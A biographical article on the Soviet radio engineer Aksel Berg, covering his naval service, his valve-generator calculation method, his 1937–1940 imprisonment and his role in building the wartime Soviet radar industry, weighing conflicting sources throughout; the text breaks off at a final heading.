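# Aksel Berg: from naval radio engineer to Soviet academician

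## How did a submarine commander become a leading radio engineer?

Aksel Ivanovich Berg (1893–1979) was a Russian and later Soviet naval officer, radio engineer and scientific administrator. He commanded submarines in his twenties, wrote textbooks on radio transmitters in his thirties, and spent 29 months in prison in his forties. During the Second World War he organised the Soviet radar industry. For his last twenty years he chaired the USSR Academy of Sciences' council on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations.

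Most of what is known about Berg comes from admirers or from the police. I. L. Radunskaya's biography came out in 1971, while he was alive and in office, and it had to pass Soviet censorship. The description of its English edition in Mir Titles' *Aksel Berg A Man Of 20th Century* (2022) gives a fair idea of the tone. It says his life "consisted of several separate lives", each enough for a biography. It also calls him the "first radio physicist", which cannot be right, because Alexander Popov demonstrated a radio receiver in St Petersburg in May 1895, when Berg was eighteen months old.

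The security police left an investigation file on Berg, which a researcher was able to see only in 1993. The Iofe Foundation's *Berg Axel Ivanovich* describes photocopies of official letters from 1992 about his arrest and release. The richest source is a 2007 Russian volume edited by Ya. I. Fet. It prints archival documents and Berg's own texts alongside memoirs, but colleagues wrote much of it and its chapters sometimes give conflicting dates. Berg's own papers include diaries, notebooks, photographs of submarines and childhood drawings, according to the American Institute of Physics' catalogue entry, *A. I. Berg papers, 1908-1979*.

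### Naval service, 1914–1922

Berg was born in Orenburg, in the southern Urals. His father, a general of Finland-Swedish descent, died in 1900, and the family moved to St Petersburg. There Berg entered the Naval Corps, which trained the empire's naval officers. He joined the fleet in 1914 as a junior navigating officer on the battleship Tsesarevich.

Berg next served on the British submarine E-8 as navigator and liaison officer with the Russian command. The boat was part of a small flotilla that Britain had sent into the Baltic to fight alongside the Russians. Berg became a lieutenant in 1916.

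After the revolution Berg stayed with the fleet. In early 1918, as the Germans advanced along the Baltic coast, the Russians moved their warships from Reval (now Tallinn) and Helsinki through the frozen Gulf of Finland to Kronstadt, the island base off Petrograd. Berg did staff work during this evacuation, known as the Ice Cruise. In 1919 he returned to submarines as navigator of the Pantera, a boat of about 650 tons with a crew of some thirty. The British were by then the enemy, and that summer the Pantera's commander, Alexander Bakhtin, unsuccessfully attacked their submarine E-40. It was of the same class as the submarine in which Berg had served when Britain and Russia were allies.

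On 31 August 1919 the Pantera torpedoed and sank the British destroyer HMS Vittoria near the island of Seskar. It was the first success of the Soviet submarine force. Berg was probably not on board, although popular accounts of his life commonly say he was the navigator. Yu. N. Erofeev, who reconstructed Berg's naval years, cites an order of 11 August, twenty days before the sinking, giving Berg command of another submarine, the Rys.

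The usual accounts offer no evidence that Berg, newly appointed to command another submarine, went to sea as the Pantera's navigator. The order appointing him does not rule it out, because handovers run late and an officer might make one more patrol in his old boat. The Pantera's log or crew list for the day would settle the question.

The story may have arisen because Berg really had been the boat's navigator that summer. The dates of the earlier patrols are also uncertain. The U.S. Naval Institute's *submarine served two world wars* puts the attack on E-40 on 23 July, while Erofeev dates Berg's first sortie to 24 June. If these are the same patrol, one of the dates is off by about a month. Both dates are before the order of 11 August, so the discrepancy does not affect the question of the Vittoria.

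Berg's later commands are easier to trace. According to the biographical notice *Axel Ivanovich Berg*, he took a refresher course for submarine officers from March 1920 to August 1921, then commanded the Volk from August and the Zmeya from October. The Zmeya was unfit for operations when he took over, and he and his crew spent three months getting her ready. In 1922 the Baltic submarine division made him a "Hero of Labour" for the work. The notice also calls the Zmeya the first submarine commissioned by the Soviet Navy. This can only be true in some narrow sense, perhaps of boats restored after the civil war, because she dated from the tsarist building programme and the Pantera had already fought and won under the Soviet flag.

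Berg injured his hand while preparing the submarine Zmeya, and the injury went untreated. He had also suffered gas poisoning, a constant danger in a closed hull full of batteries and engines. Together, the injury and the poisoning ended his sea service in 1922, when he was 28. That same year he helped draft the navy's rules for submarine service.

### Study and teaching

Berg had already begun to study engineering. He attended the Polytechnic in Petrograd and then the electrical engineering department of the Naval Academy, the navy's school of advanced study, and graduated with honours in 1925. The lecture courses among his papers date from 1922, according to the American Institute of Physics catalogue, so he seems to have been lecturing, or at least preparing to, almost as soon as he came ashore.

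Radio was a good field for a naval officer to enter in 1923. Ships out of sight of land had no other way to communicate with their bases, and the technology was changing. Older transmitters had made radio waves with sparks, electric arcs or rotating machines. The new ones used the valve, or vacuum tube, a glass bulb in which a small voltage controls a much larger current. Few senior engineers had trained on valves, so someone learning the subject then was not far behind the people teaching it.

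He taught at the Naval Engineering School, the Naval Academy and the Leningrad Electrotechnical Institute, a civilian school where Popov had been a professor. At the Naval Engineering School he also built up a radio laboratory. His textbooks grew out of this teaching. The early ones, from the mid-1920s, introduced valves and the general theory of radio. *Fundamentals of Radio-Engineering Calculations* followed in 1928 and *Theory and Calculation of Valve Generators* in 1932. As these titles show, he wanted students to be able to do the calculations for a design.

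### The method for valve generators

Radio engineers remember Berg for the work on valve generators in his 1932 book. A valve generator is the part of a transmitter that turns steady electrical power into rapidly alternating power for the aerial. Its designer needs to know how much power it will deliver, how much it will draw, and whether the difference, which turns into heat, will destroy the valve.

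In the simplest valve, a hot cathode gives off electrons, a positively charged anode collects them, and a wire grid sits between the two. If the grid is negative enough, no current reaches the anode. As the grid voltage rises past a cut-off point, current starts to flow and then increases. The graph of current against grid voltage is a curve with a rounded foot, a fairly straight middle and a flattening top, and it has no convenient formula. A designer could read the current off the measured curve at many instants of the cycle and add up the results by hand, but would have to start again after every change in the operating voltages.

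Berg began by replacing the curve with straight lines. Below cut-off the current is zero. Above it, the current rises linearly with the grid voltage, with a slope S measured in milliamperes per volt. The error is largest at the curve's rounded foot, but the foot is only a small part of the range in a powerful transmitter, where the grid voltage swings through hundreds of volts.

The second step concerns the shape of the current. The grid receives a fixed voltage, the bias, plus a smooth cosine oscillation of amplitude U. With the valve idealised as above, the anode current simply copies the top of each cosine wave and cuts off the rest. What remains is a train of rounded pulses, one per cycle. A single number describes their shape: the cut-off angle θ, which is half the part of the cycle during which current flows, counting a full cycle as 360°. At θ = 180° the valve conducts all the time,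 at 90° for half of each cycle and at 60° for a third. If x is the phase, measured from the middle of the pulse, and I is the peak current, then during the pulse

i = I (cos x − cos θ) / (1 − cos θ)

and for the rest of the cycle i = 0.

The third step is to split the pulses into components. Joseph Fourier had shown more than a century earlier that a repeating wave is the sum of a constant part, a cosine at the basic frequency (the fundamental) and waves at two, three and more times that frequency (the harmonics). Only the first two matter for the power balance. The supply delivers the constant part, and the fundamental produces the useful output because the anode feeds a tuned circuit that responds strongly at that frequency and hardly at all at the others. The tuned circuit also allows a transmitter to run on pulses and still send out a smooth wave.

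The constant part is the average of i over the cycle. For the fundamental, one multiplies i by cos x before averaging and then doubles the result. As fractions of the peak current, the two integrals come to

α0 = (sin θ − θ cos θ) / (π(1 − cos θ))

α1 = (θ − sin θ cos θ) / (π(1 − cos θ))

with θ in radians. These and the corresponding numbers for the harmonics are the Berg coefficients. They depend on θ and on nothing else: the make of valve, its slope and its voltages have all dropped out. So one table, worked out once, serves every transmitter.

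The supply power is the supply voltage times the constant current, and the output power is half the product of the fundamental current and the amplitude of the anode voltage swing. In the ideal case the anode voltage swings down to zero, so its amplitude equals the supply voltage and the efficiency is α1/(2α0). The last column below gives the amplitude of grid oscillation needed to reach a given peak current, taking the 90° case as 1.

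| Cut-off angle θ | α0 | α1 | Ideal efficiency | Relative grid swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 120° | 0.406 | 0.536 | 66% | 0.67 |
| 90° | 0.318 | 0.500 | 78.5% | 1 |
| 60° | 0.218 | 0.391 | 90% | 2 |
| 30° | 0.111 | 0.215 | 97% | 7.5 |

Short pulses waste less power because the current flows when the voltage across the valve is near its lowest. The heat produced in the valve at any instant is the current times that voltage, and a narrower pulse means less current flows while the voltage is higher.

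Suppose a designer wants 500 watts from a 2,000-volt supply, still in the ideal case. The fundamental current must be 0.5 amperes. At θ = 90°, the table gives a peak current of 0.5/0.5 = 1 ampere and a supply current of 0.318 amperes. The supply gives 637 watts, of which 137 heat the valve. At θ = 60°, the peak current rises to 0.5/0.391 = 1.28 amperes, but the supply current falls to 0.279 amperes. The supply then gives about 558 watts, and the heat drops by more than half, to 58 watts.

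The disadvantage of the 60° angle is that peak current is 28% higher than at 90°, and a cathode can emit only so many electrons. If emission is the limiting factor, the same valve delivers 22% less power at 60° than at 90°. The smaller angle also needs a much stronger drive. With a slope of 5 milliamperes per volt, the grid oscillation needs an amplitude of 200 volts at 90° and about 510 volts at 60°, so the preceding stage of the transmitter has to be bigger. The choice between the two angles therefore depends on whether the valve is closer to its emission limit or to overheating.

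A 60° stage also distorts speech that an earlier stage has put on the wave as variations in its strength. The bias lies so far below cut-off that when the grid oscillation halves, its peaks only just reach cut-off and the current stops altogether. At 90° the bias sits exactly at cut-off, so halving the oscillation halves the output current and the variations come through intact. A 60° stage still suits Morse code, where the wave is either on or off.

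Real valves fall short of the ideal efficiencies because the anode must stay somewhat positive to keep collecting electrons. If its voltage swings through only 90% of the supply voltage, the efficiencies drop to about 71% and 81%. When the anode voltage falls too low, the grid draws current that would otherwise reach the anode, the top of the current pulse dips, and the simple table no longer applies.

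None of the mathematics was new in 1932, but Berg arranged it, as a teacher would, into a routine that an ordinary engineer could complete with a slide rule. The engineer chose an angle, looked up two numbers, and checked that the valve could withstand the peak current, heat and drive. If a check failed, the engineer tried another angle.

### Equipping the fleet

By then Berg was also deciding what the navy should buy. From 1927 he chaired the section for radio communication and radio navigation on the navy's Scientific and Technical Committee, which judged new equipment. Two programmes from this part of his career, Blokada-1 and Blokada-2, were plans for re-equipping the fleet with radio as a single system. Planning this way matters more for radio than for most naval equipment, because a transmitter is useless unless someone else has a receiver for the same frequencies.

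In 1932 the laboratory Berg had created at the Naval Engineering School became the basis of NIMIS, the navy's communications research institute in Leningrad, which he headed. Its remit later included telemechanics, the remote control of machinery. In November 1935 the navy gave him the rank of engineer-flagship second class, which put him among its most senior engineers.

His rise owed much to the number of posts he held at once. Other Soviet engineers knew as much about valves, but Berg also taught the naval officers who would use the equipment and the civilian students who might later design it, wrote books for both, and had a say in what the fleet ordered. These roles also made him easy to blame when something went wrong with naval radio. He ran NIMIS until December 1937, when the NKVD, the Soviet security police, arrested him and accused him of sabotaging it.

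## Why was Berg arrested in 1937, and why was he released?

The NKVD arrested Berg at his Leningrad flat on the night of 25–26 December 1937, which is why some accounts give the 25th and others the 26th. Until then the state had seemed to favour him. He had held the Order of the Red Star since 1933, and in January 1936 he received a doctorate without defending a thesis, according to Literaturnaya Gazeta's *sovetskiy shved* (2023).

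Most of the following account of the case comes from Erofeev, who read the investigation file, number 39612-37. The file ties Berg to the "military conspiracy" supposedly led by Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the best-known commander in the Red Army. According to the *Shvernik Report on the trial against Tukhachevsky and other members* (2009), a translation of a Communist Party commission's later review of the affair, a special session of the Supreme Court condemned Tukhachevsky and other senior officers to death on 11 June 1937 for treason, terror and military conspiracy. The Soviet Supreme Court annulled the verdicts in 1957, so the NKVD had accused Berg of joining a plot that never existed.

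The charges against Berg closely followed Marshal Tukhachevsky's. Both men were charged under the Russian crial code with treason by a serviceman (Article 58-1"b") and taking part in a counter-revolutionary organisation (Article 58-11). Berg's third charge was anti-Soviet agitation (Article 58-10), according to the archival letter of June 1992 that the Iofe Foundation summarises, whereas Tukhachevsky's was terror. The treason charge alone was enough to have Berg shot. Agitation in peacetime normally meant prison, though popular accounts say that every charge against him carried the death penalty.

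Berg's work on military radio probably explains how investigators connected him to Marshal Tukhachevsky, who had run the Red Army's armaments programme in the early 1930s. The navy still belonged to the same commissariat then, and anyone ordering new military radio equipment was likely to deal with Tukhachevsky's office. After Tukhachevsky's trial the arrests spread, because interrogators pressed each prisoner for the names of others. The head of the navy, Vladimir Orlov, was in prison by the summer. Berg was also a general's son and a former tsarist officer with a foreign surname, all of which counted against people in 1937.

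### Seven records and one voice

The file contains seven interrogation records in which people gave Berg's name. These count for much less than seven witnesses would in an ordinary criminal case, because the testimonies of two of the men, Suvorov and Rostovtsev, are nearly identical in wording.

Even people who agree about what happened don't describe it in the same sentences. NKVD investigators wrote up interrogation records, often in their own phrases rather than the prisoner's, and the prisoner signed them. Most likely, an investigator dictated both of the matching passages or copied one from the other. In that case, the two records amount to one statement written by an investigator. The match is not direct evidence about the other five, but they came out of the same system.

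The accusations themselves were that Berg had stalled the navy's radio equipment, recruited colleagues into the conspiracy and spied for Germany.

The first charge, sabotage, was easy to make and hard to disprove, because new equipment nearly always arrives late and some of it doesn't work. But according to Military Review, Berg's Blokada-1 programme had already put new radio equipment into the fleet, and he was starting on its successor in 1937. This record counts against the charge, although it can't show that every delay was innocent.

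The spying charge rested on a real connection with Germany. In September 1928 the navy sent Berg there for two months to choose and buy underwater listening equipment. He visited the Elektroakustik works in Kiel and Atlas-Werke in Bremen and brought back samples for Soviet submarines. Military Review also lists a trip to the United States in 1929 and two to Italy, in 1930 and 1932, where Mussolini received him. It says the NKVD later treated these trips as grounds for suspecting him of sabotage and espionage.

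When Berg travelled to Germany, the Soviet and German armed forces were secretly co-operating, and buying from German firms was government policy. That ended after Hitler took power in 1933. By 1937 a Soviet officer who had spent weeks in Kiel could come under suspicion for it, even though his government had sent him.

### The quarrel with Bekauri

One piece of the evidence against Berg had a real dispute behind it. Vladimir Bekauri (1882–1938) was an inventor who ran Ostekhbyuro, a bureau for secret military inventions, according to the Iofe Center's *Bekauri Vladimir Ivanovich*. The bureau was known for radio-controlled weapons, including mines and unmanned boats. NIMIS also worked on remote control, so the two organisations had some reason to compete.

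Berg and Bekauri had fallen out before the arrests began, and the investigators used the quarrel in their case. Engineers who judge equipment for a navy are supposed to object to some of it, but if the NKVD assumed that an engineer was an enemy, it treated each objection as an attempt to keep a weapon from the fleet. The quarrel was more useful to an investigator than an invented meeting of conspirators because it had really happened and other people could confirm it, so he had to supply only the motive.

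The NKVD also arrested Bekauri, in September 1937, and shot him the following February. By the investigators' own logic, opposing an enemy of the people should have counted in Berg's favour, but the cases did not have to be consistent with one another.

### What Berg said under pressure

Berg gave false statements in prison, some of them about other people. In November 1938, after eleven months in custody, he took part in a formal confrontation with his colleague Kerig, a procedure in which investigators had one person repeat an accusation to another's face. Berg accused Kerig, and Kerig denied it.

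An accusation of that kind could lead to a man's death, but this one was coerced. The party leadership had authorised "physical pressure" on prisoners the year before, and popular accounts say that interrogators beat Berg. Kerig's refusal shows that a prisoner could sometimes hold out, but not what had been done to either man beforehand.

Berg later retracted his statements. The retractions deserve more weight than the accusations because he had little to gain by retracting falsely, and a prisoner who took back a confession risked facing the same treatment that had produced it.

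Erofeev warns against expecting too much from a file like this. It is good evidence of whom the police questioned, when they did so, and which charges they settled on, but it is nearly worthless as evidence of what Berg did before his arrest unless something outside the file supports it. Outside evidence supports the quarrel with Bekauri but not the conspiracy.

According to Military Review, Berg never discussed the reasons for his arrest and only joked about it. He would say that his ancestors had gone from the Varangians to the Greeks, and he had gone from the nobles to the convicts. "From the Varangians to the Greeks" is the name of the old Viking trade route to Constantinople, and the second phrase rhymes with it in Russian.

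### Why the case collapsed

The confrontation with Kerig took place in November 1938, the month Soviet policy on arrests changed. On 17 November the Soviet leadership ordered an end to mass arrests and criticised the NKVD for relying on confessions instead of investigating. Eight days later Lavrenty Beria replaced Nikolai Yezhov as head of the NKVD. Arrests and torture continued under Beria, but prosecutors regained some power to question weak cases, and thousands of dismissed or imprisoned officers returned to service over the next eighteen months.

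Berg's own case moved slowly. Military Review says the NKVD transferred him that November from Kronstadt to Butyrka prison in Moscow, then sent him back in December "to end the investigation". The investigation continued for another seventeen months.

On 8 May 1940 the naval prosecutor's office explained that it was dropping the case because investigators had not collected enough evidence to support the charges. Berg had by then withdrawn his own statements. The remaining evidence was largely statements from other prisoners, and it was hard to tell whose words were in those attributed to Suvorov and Rostovtsev. The archival letter dates the closure of the case to 9 May. The decision ordered Berg's immediate release, but he was not freed until 28 May. He had spent 884 days in custody without a trial.

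The prosecutor found insufficient evidence against Berg, but did not say that he was innocent or that the conspiracy was fictitious, which no Soviet official could have said in 1940. This does not explain why somebody reviewed his case properly when so many equally unfounded ones had ended in executions. Part of the answer must be that his case was still open when the rules changed. Many of the men arrested around the same time, including Bekauri, were dead by then. The navy's shortage of experienced engineers may also have helped, although the official ground for closing the case does not mention it.

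### The prison stories

In the best-known story about his imprisonment, Berg confesses under beating to having spied for years for the navy of Switzerland, which has no coast. The story is possible, because prisoners did sometimes confess to absurdities in the hope that a later reader would see through them. But the spying charge Erofeev describes concerned Germany, and Berg joked about his arrest, so this may be another of his jokes. The story may also have started as a mix-up with a false but more believable charge of spying for the Swedish navy. Berg's family was of Swedish descent, and "Swedish" and "Swiss" are easy to confuse in Russian as well as English.

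Another story credits his release to Kliment Voroshilov, Stalin's long-serving defence commissar. The dates make a formal intervention unlikely. The navy got its own commissariat on 30 December 1937, a few days after Berg's arrest, and Voroshilov lost the defence post on 7 May 1940, the day before the prosecutor gave his reasons. He stayed in the Politburo and could still have intervened informally. The 1992 letter attributes the closure to the navy's prosecutor and contains no hint of a patron.

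Berg is also supposed to have demanded his uniform when he was released from prison. He may have asked for it, since he cared about the navy and had lost his rank without a trial. If so, he does not seem to have received it before he got home. Military Review quotes his daughter Marina's recollection of opening the door to a thin, poorly dressed man who seemed both familiar and a stranger.

The claim that matters most for Berg's career is that he spent part of his sentence developing military communications in a *sharashka*, a prison design bureau where the NKVD put captive engineers to work. Berg was never sentenced, but that doesn't rule out the claim, because the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev worked in such a bureau before his own trial. The places where Berg was held are better evidence. According to Erofeev, he was in prisons in Kronstadt and Moscow. The archival letter and Literaturnaya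 Gazeta both name general prison No. 3 in Kronstadt, and the newspaper reports that he was under investigation there for almost two and a half years.

None of these sources mentions a design bureau. The letter's omission is weak evidence that Berg never worked in one, since its summary also leaves out the weeks in Butyrka. The omission from the two popular articles is stronger evidence, because both were written to praise him and would probably have included the story of an engineer designing radios for the fleet in a prison workshop. The timing also makes such work less likely, because the NKVD was gathering its design bureaus into a central organisation in the winter of 1938–39, and by then Berg was back in Kronstadt. His biography should leave out the bureau unless a transfer order or a staff list turns up.

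The story may have come from a prison meeting between Berg and Tupolev. Military Review reports that meeting and says Berg also met the future marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky and the physicist Pyotr Lukirsky in prison. Tupolev was held in Moscow, so he and Berg could have met in Butyrka in late 1938. Tupolev's prison bureau later became famous, and people retelling the story could easily have placed Berg there too.

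### Released, but not cleared

Berg got his rank and degrees back and returned to the Naval Academy to run a department, though sources disagree on which one. Literaturnaya Gazeta says it was ships' electrical engineering, while Military Review says it was navigation, then general tactics. In May 1941, a year after his release, the navy made him an engineer-rear-admiral. The Russian for rear admiral is *kontr-admiral*, and Berg told his friends he had gone from counter-revolutionary to counter-admiral.

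The treason case against Berg had failed only for lack of evidence, and its legal status stayed as the prosecutor had left it for the rest of Berg's life. Soviet courts began to clear victims of the purges in the 1950s, but mostly by overturning convictions, and Berg had none. The case was still in the archive when he became an admiral and a deputy minister of defence.

Berg was formally rehabilitated thirteen years after his death, under the Russian law on victims of political repression. According to the Iofe Foundation's description, the certificate clearing him came from the prosecutor's office of Orenburg Region, where he was born, and is dated 5 October 1992. Some accounts give 18 October 1991, which is the date of the law itself. One of the two provisions the certificate cites, in Article 5, covers anti-Soviet agitation. The law no longer treated this as a crime, so clearing him of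 that charge did not depend on whether he had ever said anything against the Soviet government.

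## What did Berg do for Soviet radar and military electronics?

Soviet engineers had already built working radar without Berg by the time the navy's prosecutor dropped the case against him in May 1940. But they lacked factories to make it in quantity and someone with enough authority to demand them. Berg spent most of the 1940s working on that problem.

Radar finds distant objects by the radio waves they reflect. The most useful kind sends out short pulses and times the echo to measure the distance. Radio waves travel 300,000 kilometres a second, so the echo from an aircraft 100 kilometres away comes back after two thirds of a millisecond.

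### Soviet radar before 1943

Yuri Mazhorov (2003), who directed Berg's radar institute from 1968 to 1985, wrote the fullest short history of it outside the 2007 volume. He dates the first successful Soviet radar experiments to 1934 and 1935. A factory team under Pavel Oshchepkov built a detection set called Elektrovizor in 1935, but the NKVD arrested Oshchepkov two years later. Meanwhile, Yuri Kobzarev, P. A. Pogorelko and N. Ya. Chernetsov were building the country's first pulse radar at the Leningrad Physico-Technical Institute.

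Mazhorov says their 1937 model could detect aircraft more than 100 kilometres away. Other histories give much shorter ranges for that year, so he has probably credited the first model with a later result. In 1941 the three men received a Stalin Prize for the work.

A separate group in Kharkov worked on the magnetron, a valve that generates very short radio waves. Kostenko, Nosich and Tishchenko write in *Development of the First Soviet Three-Coordinate L-Band Pulsed Radar in Kharkov* (2001) that Abram Slutskin's magnetrons there matched the best in the world for power and frequency. The Kharkov radar measured an aircraft's distance, direction and height, all of which anti-aircraft gunners need.

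Soviet radar fared much better in design than in production, where there is more truth to the complaint in an unsigned Weapons and Warfare article that competent engineers were thwarted. The Leningrad institute and a radio industry institute began developing an early-warning radar, the Redut, in 1939, and the armed forces adopted it in 1940. But according to Mazhorov, industry had made only 12 to 14 Reduts by the time Germany invaded in June 1941. Britain had gone to war in 1939 with about twenty radar stations on its coast.

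Berg almost certainly did not develop the Redut-K, the naval version that the cruiser Molotov carried from April 1941, though popular accounts sometimes credit him with it. The Redut was already under development while he was in prison, and after his release he was teaching in Leningrad, while the Molotov belonged to the Black Sea Fleet. Kobzarev, who knew the early radar engineers better than most, recalled that Berg first saw a working pulse radar at Toksovo, north of Leningrad, after the war had begun. Kobzarev may have the date wrong by some months, but Berg is very unlikely to have developed a pulse radar before he had seen one.

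### From Samarkand to the Kremlin

The Naval Academy left Leningrad during the war and ended up in Samarkand, in Central Asia. Berg was there in March 1943 when he was summoned to Moscow.

He was by then an engineer-rear-admiral, a rank he received on 21 May 1941. Some accounts give the date as 21 May 1940, but he was still in custody that day, and the navy did not appoint its first admirals under the new system of ranks until June 1940.

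Berg spent the next four months persuading officials that the country needed a radar industry. Few of them knew what radar was, so he and his colleagues explained it with posters and briefings. The campaign ended on 4 July 1943, when the State Defence Committee, the small wartime body under Stalin, issued a decree on radar.

Accounts differ on who won Stalin over. Some credit Nikolai Voronov, the head of Soviet artillery, and others Alexander Golovanov, who commanded the long-range bombers. Both had good reasons to want radar. Voronov's anti-aircraft guns wasted most of their shells, and Golovanov's crews had to find their targets at night. Both also saw Stalin regularly, unlike Berg.

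Berg said he had a long private talk with Stalin. His name does not appear in the published log of visitors to Stalin's Kremlin office, in which duty secretaries recorded arrivals and departures. The log is good evidence against a long meeting in that room, since a secretary would have had to miss Berg both arriving and leaving. It does not cover Stalin's dacha or his Kremlin flat, where Stalin also received people.

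So the meeting may have happened somewhere else, or Berg may have retold a short exchange at a larger gathering as a private talk. He liked a good story, as his jokes about prison show. A note made at the time would be better evidence than any later retelling, and there may be one in his diaries or in the personal letters from 1941 onwards listed in the American Institute of Physics catalogue.

The competing claims can be reconciled. Golovanov and Voronov could get Stalin's attention, but neither could have drafted a plan for a new branch of industry, as Berg could. Most likely the commanders got Stalin to listen, Berg and the other engineers supplied the plan, and each man later remembered his own part best.

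### The decree of 4 July 1943

The decree set up a Radar Council attached to the State Defence Committee. Georgy Malenkov, a Central Committee secretary and one of the most powerful men in the country, chaired it, with Berg as his deputy. The council had to work out what radar the army and navy needed, bring good scientists and engineers into the field, collect what was known about radar at home and abroad, and advise on imports. It also had to ensure that industry made the sets properly and in quantity.

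Its members included Golovanov, the heads of the aircraft and electrical industries, and several engineers, Kobzarev among them. This mixture was practical because an engineer could explain why a set kept failing to both the commander who wanted it and the commissar whose factories made it in the same meeting.

The decree also ordered industry, as a first priority, to improve and mass-produce the Redut and a related early-warning set, a radar for night fighters, equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and the SON-2, which directed anti-aircraft guns.

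The SON-2 was a Soviet copy of the British GL Mark II set, which worked on a wavelength of about five metres. Weapons and Warfare says the crew found an aircraft's direction by turning the whole assembly, using aerials on the left and right, and found its height by moving a third aerial up and down. The article adds that the set had little or no ability to direct fire at an aircraft the gunners could not see.

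Mazhorov says that anti-aircraft guns needed 9,000 to 10,000 shells to bring down an aircraft without gun-laying radar, and almost ten times fewer with it. A radar can save many shells even if it cannot aim the guns alone. Distance, the hardest thing to judge by eye, is the easiest to measure by radar, so a crew could follow the aircraft through a sight or in a searchlight beam and take the range from the set. Some of the improvement must also have come from better-trained crews.

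The council had no factories, so it depended for production on the commissariats, the ministries of the time, which had their own targets to meet. The decree was meant to get round this. It created a main directorate for the radar industry inside the Commissariat of the Electrical Industry and made Berg a deputy commissar there.

This gave him some direct authority over production but put him in an awkward position. On the council he was Malenkov's deputy and the electrical industry commissar, Ivan Kabanov, was an ordinary member, but in the commissariat Kabanov was his superior. Berg held the commissariat post only until October 1944. Popular accounts that call him "minister of electronic technology" are wrong, since no such ministry existed until the 1960s.

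Radar sets also needed special valves and cathode-ray tubes, and on the same day the State Defence Committee founded an institute for them at Fryazino, near Moscow. V. Proleyko, writing about electronics and war, says that by the end of the century the Soviet Union and the United States had gone further than any other country towards making the whole range of electronic devices. In 1943 the Soviet Union was far from that stage and was still copying a British gun-laying radar.

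The decree's date is not in dispute, but its number is uncertain. Mazhorov gives No. 3683, while most references give 3686. A further resolution followed on 17 July, during the Battle of Kursk, and dealt with premises for the council, the industry directorate, a design bureau and a new research institute. The archives list it as GKO (1943) No. 3758, after the Russian initials of the committee, which was Stalin's war cabinet.

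### Working under Malenkov

Berg's diary records his difficulties with Malenkov, some of which came from the way the council was set up. Berg ran its daily work, but the commissars he had to push outranked him and could wait for an order from above. That order usually had to come from Malenkov, who was also overseeing aircraft production and had little time for radar. When Malenkov was unavailable, Berg had little power despite his grand title.

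The diary deserves to be taken seriously because a former prisoner took a real risk by writing that he was having trouble with a member of the State Defence Committee. Still, a diary gives only one side of a quarrel, usually on the writer's worst days.

The council was also able to act only because Malenkov backed it, since a body of engineers with no factories would have got nowhere in 1943 without a patron of his rank. The two men were still working together in 1946, when the government set up a committee on rocket weapons with Malenkov as its first chairman and Berg as a member. Berg remained deputy chairman of the Radar Council until 1947, two years after the State Defence Committee closed.

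### TsNII-108

The research institute that the decree ordered began as VNII-108 and became TsNII-108 in 1947. Literaturnaya Gazeta calls Berg one of its founders and its first director. The institute took over classrooms and lecture halls that had belonged to the Stalin Industrial Academy and an economics institute. According to Mazhorov, it had no equipment or staff.

In 1944 the institute took 29 people from a design bureau, including Pogorelko and Chernetsov, who had worked on the first pulse radar. It also took a group of scientists from Moscow University and recruited some of the country's best theoretical physicists, among them Vladimir Fock and Mikhail Leontovich. By 1 December it employed 542 people, including 247 engineers and technicians. Berg was good at recruiting, and as deputy chairman of the Radar Council he could get people transferred when an ordinary director could not.

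Berg was less involved in running the institute. Mazhorov says that the chief engineer, A. M. Kugushev, had to organise all the research and production. Berg also had work to do at a council and a commissariat, so he can't have spent much time in the laboratories.

The institute completed 64 research and development projects between 1943 and 1945. Mazhorov picks out a television link that sent a ground radar's picture to fighter aircraft to guide pilots towards the enemy, and TON, a small radar that warned a bomber's crew of an attack from behind.

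After the war Fock, Leontovich and Boris Vvedensky studied how radio waves travel close to the ground, which sets a limit on any radar. Because the Earth is curved, a low aircraft stays hidden below the horizon. If R is the Earth's radius, h₁ the height of the aerial and h₂ the height of the aircraft, then the greatest distance at which a straight line can join them is about

d = √(2Rh₁) + √(2Rh₂)

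An aerial 10 metres up has a straight line of sight to an aircraft flying at 1,000 metres from about 124 kilometres away, but if the aircraft is at 100 metres, the distance falls to about 47 kilometres. Radio waves bend a little around the Earth, by an amount that depends on their wavelength, so the signal fades gradually beyond the horizon. Fock worked out how to calculate its strength there, and won a Stalin Prize for it. Designers could then estimate a radar's range against low aircraft before building it.

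The institute's post-war radars used much shorter waves than the SON-2. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the aerial. With a 3-centimetre wave, an aerial 1.5 metres across gives a beam a little over one degree wide. A 5-metre wave would need an aerial 250 metres across to give the same beam. The SNAR-1, which Alexander Raspletin and G. Ya. Guskov designed for artillery reconnaissance, worked at 3 centimetres and went into production. So did the PSBN, an airborne radar for navigating and for bombing targets the crew could not see.

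V. P. Sosulnikov began work there on a much larger radar, the Dunay, to detect ballistic missiles at long range. It transmitted continuously instead of in pulses.

### From radar to jamming

TsNII-108 also learned how to defeat radar. This work, which Mazhorov says Berg actively supported, grew out of the institute's early efforts to make its own sets resist interference. Protecting a radar requires working out how an enemy would jam it, so the institute already had most of the necessary knowledge.

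A jammer has a large advantage over a distant radar. The radar's signal has to travel to the aircraft and back, so its echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The signal from a jammer on the aircraft travels only one way, so it weakens with the square. If the distance doubles, the echo becomes 16 times weaker and the jamming 4 times weaker. A small transmitter can therefore hide a distant aircraft, but if the aircraft comes close enough, the echo becomes stronger than the jamming.

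The institute's first jammers wasted much of this advantage. They sent out continuous noise across a band 6 to 50 megahertz wide, and an operator tuned them by hand to the enemy radar's frequency. If the noise covers 50 megahertz and the radar's receiver accepts 2, only 4% of the jammer's power has any effect. A radar with a rotating aerial also escaped most of the noise, because it was vulnerable mainly when the aerial pointed at the jammer.

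Mazhorov led the work on the next type of jammer. When it received a pulse, it measured the frequency in a fraction of a microsecond and sent back false echoes on the same frequency. Almost all Soviet jammers worked this way from 1960. Berg no longer ran the institute by then, so the invention should not be credited to him.

In the late 1950s the government moved most of TsNII-108's radar work, including air-defence, artillery and bombing radar, to separate institutes, and many of the leading engineers went with it. A profile of Sosulnikov in Literaturnaya Gazeta partly confirms this, reporting that in 1958 he and several colleagues moved from TsNII-108, which then belonged to the Ministry of Defence, to a factory and institute that specialised in long-range radar. Mazhorov writes that TsNII-108's focus shifted from radar to countering radar.

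The institute passed from the Ministry of Defence to the State Committee for Radio Electronics in 1959, and in 1966 it became TsNIRTI, the lead organisation for electronic warfare in the radio industry. It has been named after Berg since 2004.

### The Academy

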